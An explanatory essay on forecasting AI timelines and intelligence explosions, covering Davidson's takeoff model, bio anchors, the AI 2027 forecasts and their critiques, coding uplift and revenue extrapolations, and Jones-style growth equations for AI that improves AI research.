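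The length of takeoff depends on how far AI has to go between the two thresholds and how fast it gets there. Davidson measured the distance in effective compute. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence is weak, as he says, and points in different directions:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which gives about five orders of magnitude.
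- People with 10 per cent larger brains score about five IQ points higher. Extending this "heroically", as Davidson puts it, a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points, enough to cover the distance. A tenfold larger AI model needs roughly a hundredfold more training, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
- If AI could learn the first fifth of tasks from feedback within seconds but needed feedback over months for the rest, the distance would exceed five orders of magnitude.
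- Firms often find it hard to automate only part of a job. AI that can do so profitably may already be close to doing the whole job, which would make the distance smaller.

To estimate the speed of takeoff, Davidson first left out any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Growth would slow once a developer could no longer increase the share of the world's chips it used for one training run. Davidson estimated average growth of about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a takeoff of eight years.

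He then added automation. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in an economy. The people who did them move to the other half, which now gets twice as much labour. If AI keeps pace on its own half, total output doubles. AI could do much more than keep pace, because firms can run many copies, but the tasks that still need people would increasingly hold output back. Davidson guessed that this extra effect could at most quadruple output again. In general, when AI has automated a fraction x of tasks, output rises by a factor between

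1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^3

The gain is between 1.25 and about 2 times for a fifth of tasks, and between 4 and 64 times for three quarters. The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's guess about how badly the remaining tasks hold back the others.

He applied the same reasoning to research on chips and algorithms. AI that can do a fifth of that research speeds it up a little, and the faster research produces AI that can do more of it. The feedback loop therefore starts long before full automation and strengthens gradually, whereas Good's loop starts only once a machine surpasses every human.

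In Davidson's full simulation, takeoff lasted about twelve years without AI's help and about five with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs and got a median of about three years. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the date Cotra's training requirements gave without AI's help.

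If the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between the model's two thresholds makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. The wider gap means the first threshold is lower, so AI starts helping with research earlier.

The forecast still depended on the anchors after the feedback was added. Davidson found that the training requirement affected takeoff length more than any other input. When he lowered its median from 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and full automation moved earlier, to about 2034. Anyone persuaded by Yudkowsky's objection therefore has reason to doubt Davidson's dates too.

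Davidson kept three years as his own median but widened the range at both ends. He thought AI ability might jump suddenly, which the model rules out, and that companies take time to collect data and put new systems to use, which the model leaves out.

### How the projections compare with events

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares both forecasts with what happened. Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and the price of computing, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year when it grew by about 200 per cent. Effective compute rose 10.7-fold a year, while Alexander says they had expected 3.6-fold.

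Cotra had warned that this was the weakest part of her work. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems and found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. This adjustment made her estimate less accurate, but the estimate would have been too low even without it, because halving every 16 months means efficiency gains of about 70 per cent a year, far below 200 per cent.

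Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard, and Hernandez and Brown had used an easy one. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues give for matching GPT-2 equals about 2.5-fold a year, somewhat less than the threefold in Alexander's comparison. Algorithmic efficiency has no single growth rate, so forecasters have to assume that the rate they measured on one task will apply to a very different one, which is a mild form of the problem Yudkowsky complained about.

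The error matters because growth compounds. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes about eleven years to cover the 11.5 factors of ten between GPT-3 and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, so the date moves from 2049 to 2031 with no change to the anchor. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer data, which moved its date for full automation from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate, a judgement with little measurement behind it, that AI systems in late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. This cut the compute needed for full automation about 5,000-fold.

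The corrected date agrees with many current forecasts, which Alexander counts in the method's favour, but agreement among forecasts is weak evidence. Nobody can check yet whether the date is right. Davidson's estimate of takeoff length is just as hard to check, partly because there is no good way to measure what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate.

Cotra's stated uncertainty was also too small. She gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median of current forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that she entered chip prices and algorithmic progress as fixed trends instead of ranges. Her wide range of dates therefore left out most of her uncertainty about the input that proved least accurate.

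Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late, though not for the reason he stressed most. In Alexander's judgement, no new approach has yet replaced deep learning in the way Yudkowsky seemed to expect. The largest change was in 2024, when companies trained models to reason at length before answering, and Alexander doesn't think that counts. But Yudkowsky had also written in 2021 that if AI arrived by about 2025, it might well use familiar methods, and Cotra's forecast would then have been wrong in some other way. Progress with familiar methods has indeed been faster than she forecast.

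Later modellers kept effective compute and gradual automation in their models, but mostly stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute AI needs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons instead. Its forecasters choose a task length that would indicate full automation of coding, then use the trend in time horizons to estimate the effective compute required to reach it. This method uses measurements of working AI systems rather than a comparison with biology, but it still depends on the forecasters' judgement about which task length to choose.

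## Extrapolating task length, coding speed and revenue to full automation

A forecaster needs three numbers to turn a trend into a date: the present value, the doubling time, and the value at which the job counts as automated. If the doubling time stays constant, then

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required value / present value)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Forecasters can try to measure the present value and the doubling time, but they have to guess the required value, because nobody can measure it until somebody has automated the job.

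### The time-horizon model in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. To support those dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, thirty times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5 per cent of its computing budget to run thirty copies of the AI for every human research engineer.

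The forecasters started from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. METR had found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since 2024. The forecasters settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. They disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Eli Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects timed with the best engineers, which he considered equivalent to ten years on METR's tasks with METR's way of timing people.

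The table applies the formula to both choices, starting in March 2025 and counting a working year as 2,000 hours. Its last column shows the results if each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
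| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland's stricter requirement delays the date by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last, because the later doublings then take little time. Lifland gave the possibility of shrinking doubling times a 45 per cent chance and Jurkovic gave it 40 per cent. Their main argument for it was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

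The full simulation added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release, and modelled AI speeding up research along the way. In Monte Carlo runs, both forecasters got a median of 2027, though Lifland's 80 per cent range ran to 2039. After allowing for things the model left out, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

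They also built a second model, called "benchmarks and gaps". It began with the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and then added time for each skill the benchmark doesn't test. Lifland allowed three months for handling large codebases, for example, and six for working without automatic feedback. This model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, using the same structure with their own estimates, got 2032.

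### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of both models, aimed mainly at the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whatever its starting value. An AI with a time horizon of a nanosecond in March 2025 would reach infinity on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent reduction, and the forecasters had given little justification for the 10 per cent and no range of uncertainty.

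METR had then measured only eleven models, too few to settle the matter. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three parameters, and both fitted about equally well. On one curve, task length reached infinity before 2030, while on the other it had reached only a few months by then. titotal also ran the simulation backwards and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was already about 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent.

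The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the poor fit to the past came largely from a bug, and fixing it moved the median back by nine months. All the corrections, including some from another critic and a few of their own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. That is a large change for a model that headlined a particular year, but the authors are right that 30 per cent is still a serious possibility.

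They still defend the shape of the curve, and now think they should have put more than 45 per cent on shrinking doublings. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which it can reach with a finite amount of effective compute only if the doublings shrink. Long tasks also have more skills in common than short ones do, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so learning those skills should improve an AI's performance on many long tasks at once.

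The argument from infinity shows only that doublings must shorten at some point, not that they had begun to in 2025 or that 10 per cent is the right amount. The argument from shared skills concerns the relevant range of task lengths, but it is less certain. Benjamin Todd mentions it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and one of his readers objected that it proves too much, since a junior developer who can finish a feature in several weeks can't automatically guide a million-line project for several years.

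titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little behind it. The authors answered that people can't avoid such judgements. Somebody who decides to go to law school is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, whether or not they write down a probability. This is a fair defence of making forecasts, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer this curve to the others that fit.

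### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026 the forecasters were looking for a better measure than the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite horizon does. They now forecast a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

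Their favourite method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they expect to grow exponentially is uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. After t months, then,

uplift = 1 + 2^(t/5)

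Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Other choices give quite different dates:

| Doubling time | Uplift needed: 10 | Uplift needed: 20 | Uplift needed: 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
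| 7 months | June 2028 | February 2029 | July 2029 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. This low sensitivity to the requirement is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where plausible requirements ran from weeks of work to centuries. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies the number of doublings needed. The starting value also matters more than the requirement. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible uplift today, and starting there would put the Automated Coder in spring 2030. Starting from 4, the uplift Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, would put it in September 2027.

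The simple model keeps the doubling time fixed and leaves out AI's effect on the speed of AI research. The AI Futures Project's full model lets the doubling time change and includes that effect. With the full model, Kokotajlo's median from the uplift method moves seven months earlier, to October 2027.

One of the blog's readers asked why a speed-up of any size should show that AI can work without the people it speeds up. At an uplift of 20, a company that gave up AI would keep only a twentieth of its coding output. It would rather give up its engineers if AI alone could produce more than that. But AI alone would not produce even a twentieth if a few essential steps still needed a person. The method assumes that AI will take over those steps gradually as uplift rises. The same reader later suggested that managers might start giving work directly to AI well before engineers reach an uplift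 of 32.

### Extrapolating revenue

The third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. The AI Futures Project found that revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relation and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. Because they link revenue to capability instead of to dates, the forecast can account for slower AI progress, such as might result if companies built data centres more slowly.

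Their model has the index rising by 15 points a year at present, which would mean revenue growing tenfold each year. Anthropic's revenue has grown about that fast for several years, but the forecasters expect a slowdown soon and use a current rate of five to seven times a year. If automated coding corresponded to a hundred times today's revenue, it would arrive in two years at tenfold growth and in almost three at fivefold.

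Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since customers seldom pay for AI that doesn't help them. He calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth accelerated partly because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold, became a larger share of the total. Some of Anthropic's growth also came from taking customers from its rivals, which it can't do once it has most of the market.

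Revenue can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to capability. A company can devote more chips to serving customers, or raise its prices. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that competition could hold revenue down even as AI improved, and that suppliers who finance their own customers could raise revenue without any improvement in AI. The forecasters accept that their method leaves out some of these influences, and say they tried to allow for them intuitively when choosing the growth rate.

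### How much AI speeds up programmers

The uplift method depends on current uplift, which researchers have found very hard to measure. In the best-known experiment, run in early 2025, METR randomly assigned each task of 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

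METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18 per cent less time with AI (an uplift of about 1.2), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (an uplift of about 1.04). Both intervals are consistent with no effect.

METR thinks the true effect was larger, because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks where METR didn't allow AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. *Assessing heterogeneity*, a reanalysis, tries to quantify the missing work.

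*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of only about 20 per cent, even under assumptions chosen to favour large effects.

Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't really need one. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group.

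The same respondents put the value of AI's help at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The first two answers imply that uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months. The prediction implies a doubling time of about 20 months, which would delay the Automated Coder until 2033. People are often bad at predicting exponential growth, so the prediction is weak evidence, but the respondents didn't expect uplift to keep growing at the rate the uplift model assumes.

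Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. But the two surveys aren't comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a poll of about 130 people on the company's internal chat.

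The forecasters argue that exaggeration would affect the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown. It may well have, since enthusiasm for AI coding grew. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true gain in labour productivity with Mythos Preview at about 1.6. If the earlier 1.25 was accurate, a rise to 1.6 would mean a doubling time of 5.5 months. METR also criticised a separate Anthropic staff survey, from February 2026, for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

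### More code and more research

Records of what programmers produce avoid some of the problems with asking them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives

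researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent on coding. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked. A share of 30 per cent would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70 per cent would give 4.3.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 3.1, and depends surprisingly little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If it mostly can't, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, and AI must have raised their output per hour of coding about 23-fold for them to produce eight times as much code. If it can, they will have moved nearly all their time into coding, and a fourfold gain per hour is enough.

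A bigger problem is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2023. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the uplift to about 2. Some of the new code is also of little importance. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree. Even if researchers get 2.5 times as much done, overall AI progress speeds up by less because it also depends on computing power.

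Kwa's calculation shows how much the definition of uplift matters to the August forecast. In the simplest version of the calculation, researchers produce eight times as much code per hour. Entering 8 as the present coding uplift, instead of Kokotajlo's 2, would give a forecast of March 2027 for an Automated Coder.

To avoid counting lines of code, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each contribution to OpenAI's coding tool Codex would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of contributors' working days produced work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. Code also has to pass human review before anyone can use it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica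 report on a study in which review offset the gains from coding agents, so programmers wrote more code without finishing more software.

### Agreement between the three methods

Kokotajlo got almost the same date for the Automated Coder by extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue. He took this as some reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The three trends also rest on different evidence, namely test scores, staff opinions and customer spending. Revenue kept growing as test scores rose, though it could have stalled.

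But the methods have a lot in common. Each estimates how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, and the same model then projects when a company will have that much. If the projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. The same people also choose the requirement for each method. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brought the date forward by about six months. An impression of a model's usefulness for coding is also evidence about uplift, so it can pull two supposedly separate methods towards the same answer.

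The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the three trends have risen together than that anyone has found the point at which coding becomes fully automated.

The forecasts also differ far more between forecasters than between methods. In August 2026, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed AI development, Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90 per cent until October 2070. In November, all three moved their forecasts for automated AI research much earlier, mainly because of a new METR estimate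 of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

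## Equations for AI that improves AI

Once AI can do AI research, each improvement speeds up the next by making AI researchers cheaper to run, so a company can have more of them, but it also slows the next by using up one of the easier discoveries. Most modellers weigh these effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. In his model, people do all the research.

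### Jones's law

In the notation that Ord uses, the equation is

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which AI modellers usually take to be algorithmic efficiency. Ȧ, with a dot, is the rate at which A is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The two exponents matter most:

- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress to the number of researchers. It is at most 1, and falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52 per cent faster.
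- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles.

With β above 0, a fixed number of researchers can't keep up exponential growth. Jones's explanation for why technology has nevertheless grown exponentially was that better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, which supplied more researchers. In steady growth, the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder ideas, and

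growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. If r is 1.2 and the research workforce grows by 10 per cent a year, technology improves by 12 per cent a year.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose AI does all the research. The supply of research labour is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by the amount of research that each unit of computing power produces. If A measures that too, then

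L = CA

Using one A for both purposes assumes that training AI and running it become more efficient at the same rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that both have been doubling about every six months, though with a lot of uncertainty. Putting CA in place of L gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Modellers often hold C constant to test whether better software alone, with no new chips, could produce an intelligence explosion. A's percentage growth rate then rises over time if the exponent on A is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

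In the earlier example, with r at 1.2, a workforce growing by 10 per cent a year supports efficiency growth of 12 per cent. Because the workforce now consists of AI, it starts growing by 12 per cent too, which makes efficiency grow even faster. With r at 0.8, the same workforce would support efficiency growth of only 8 per cent, and growth would slow with each round of the loop.

The substitution is older than the recent papers. Ord credits it to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Moravec in 1999, in equations for AI that speeds up progress in computer chips.

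In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4 / (1 − 0.933) months, so A becomes infinite in the model after about five years. If β is 0.75, each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last. The table gives the efficiency gain since full automation in both cases, with r = 1 for comparison.

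| Time since full automation | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7-fold | 8-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 years | 29-fold | 64-fold | 170-fold |
| 3 years | 97-fold | 510-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 4 years | 270-fold | 4,100-fold | 12 million-fold |

The value of r makes little difference in the first year but an enormous one by the fourth, so it would be hard to tell from the first year's progress which column of the table describes the world.

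The starting speed matters more than r at first, and automation could raise it whatever r is. Forethought expects a company to have far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones, and guesses that the doubling time might fall from six months to one or two months. If λ is 0.6, ten times as much research labour would cut it to a month and a half. Even if progress then slowed, it could be very fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7 and successive doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold within a year.

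The threshold at r = 1 looks so dramatic partly because the equation uses a power of A, which means that A reaches infinity in finite time if its growth rate rises at all. Ord replaces the power with an unspecified function, so that Ȧ = f(A). The time A takes to reach infinity is then the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level of A upwards, and growth is singular only if that integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A the integral is infinite, so the growth rate rises for ever but A never reaches infinity. Ord argues that the range of functions that behave like this looks narrow only to somebody who has already assumed a power law, which nobody has derived from facts about AI research.

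### Automating research one task at a time

The substitution L = CA leaves out the period when AI does some of the research and people do the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) had already modelled that period by dividing research into many tasks, some of which machines can do. One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, who also wrote the 1995 equation.

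The outcome depends on whether a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If it mostly can't, the remaining human work limits growth. Machines that take over some more of the tasks and then stop improve technology, but don't raise its long-run growth rate. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher rate but stays exponential. Under this assumption, growth can explode only if machines can do every task.

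When every task is automated, Aghion and colleagues get the equation Ȧ = K A^(1−β), where K is the stock of machines. Better technology makes the economy richer, and the economy invests part of its output in more machines, whereas in Ord's version the machines become more efficient at research. Technology still reaches infinity at a finite date if β is below 1, which is the same condition as r above 1 because λ is 1 in this equation.

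"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" defines a Type II explosion as one in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date, as in Ord's example with the logarithm. The paper's model produces a Type I explosion when the production of goods is automated and technology improves at a steady rate.

They also show that an explosion might not require full automation. Suppose machine work can make up for human work more easily, so that a given percentage increase in one always offsets the same percentage loss in the other, however scarce the other becomes. (The percentages needn't be equal.) The condition for singular growth is then

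σ/(1 − a) × b/β > 1

Here a is the automated share of tasks in making goods, b is the automated share in research, and σ is the elasticity of output to technology. If a, b and β are all one half, growth is singular whenever σ is above one half. Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong, but he credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. So the mathematics holds, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about substitution, and it is disputed whether real research tasks can replace one another like this.

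### Multiplying along loops and adding them up

To analyse a larger system without an exact equation for every part, Cunningham and colleagues draw it as a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first helps produce the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The strength of the whole system is the sum of its loops' strengths. If that sum is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning AI progress speeds up even without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

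The standard model has two loops. Efficiency affects further progress directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. It also raises the amount of AI labour one for one, and labour raises progress with an elasticity of λ, so the second loop has a strength of 1 × λ. For the two cases above:

- β = 0.5: 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so progress accelerates.
- β = 0.75: 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85, so progress slows.

The method needs only the current elasticities, which researchers might be able to measure without knowing the full equation. But because these can change, a sum above 1 means that progress is accelerating now, and the acceleration may not last. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. AI can then at most double overall efficiency, however good it gets at that step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts" because AI will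 probably help with some parts of AI development more than others.

They use this method to calculate that sustaining acceleration would take a research gain of 15 per cent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They take r to be about 1, so research effort has to double whenever efficiency does, or rise by roughly 15 per cent per point. They compare this with a figure of 9 per cent, which comes from assuming that AI went from no help to a fourfold speed-up over 16 points, though they think fourfold is very likely too high.

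Adding up loops works if only efficiency accumulates, but chips and data accumulate too, and improvements in one can speed up improvements in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) treats this general case by modelling linked research sectors as an innovation network. Cunningham and colleagues explain the paper's condition for accelerating growth using a table, or matrix, of how much a 1 per cent improvement in each sector raises the pace of progress in every sector. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue, a number calculated from the matrix, is above 1.

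An invented example with two sectors shows what this number means:

| | Effect on the pace of software progress | Effect on the pace of chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% better chips | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Neither sector would accelerate alone, since 0.9 and 0.8 are both below 1. Suppose, however, that software improves by 1 per cent and chips by 0.78 per cent. The pace of software progress rises by 0.9 + (0.2 × 0.78), or 1.06 per cent, and the pace of chip progress rises by 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.78), or 0.82 per cent. Each gain is about 1.06 times the initial improvement in that sector. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue, and the two sectors accelerate together because it is above 1. They would not accelerate if the cross effects were 0.1 instead of 0.2. Forecasters who analyse software alone can therefore miss an explosion that depends on several sectors, although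 one that relies on chips would be delayed by the time needed to build factories.

Revenue can also create a feedback loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can operate inside a single company long before AI has much effect on the economy, and that it evidently already does. If the loop were strong enough, AI progress could accelerate even if AI did no research.

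### What changes from Good's version

Contrary to Good's assumption, full automation isn't always enough for an explosion. When β is 0.75, progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all the research and every system helps build a better one. If Aghion and colleagues' result about easy substitution applies to research, full automation isn't necessary for an explosion either.

The equations also describe growing efficiency, while Good had growing intelligence in mind. Forethought tries to account for cleverer AI researchers by counting a gain in capability as a doubling if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This puts both kinds of gain on one scale, but we still need to estimate how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

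Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the value of higher capability relative to more copies, using 2023 estimates that they consider out of date. Their range implies that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to having between 16 and 35 per cent more AI researchers. In their model, the effect on total research effort also depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. At the top of the range, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At the bottom, it would need to spend essentially all of it. This calculation includes the effect of cleverer AI researchers but not cheaper ones, while Ord's version of the Jones equation includes only the effect of cheaper ones. A model with both effects would give a stronger feedback loop than either.

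### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad bases much of his case against an intelligence explosion on what β represents in the equation. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. One of his examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept the trend going only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves. Aghion and colleagues use the same metaphor to make this point, writing that AI "would not change what is in the pond".

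Both allow for one exception. Ideas get harder to find partly because people have to learn more and more before they can add anything, and AI could absorb much more of what is already known than a person can.

The modellers reply that their equations already include diminishing returns, and Thorstad acknowledges that some do. Forethought illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AIs. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each requires one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling needs more than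 twice as many papers as the last.

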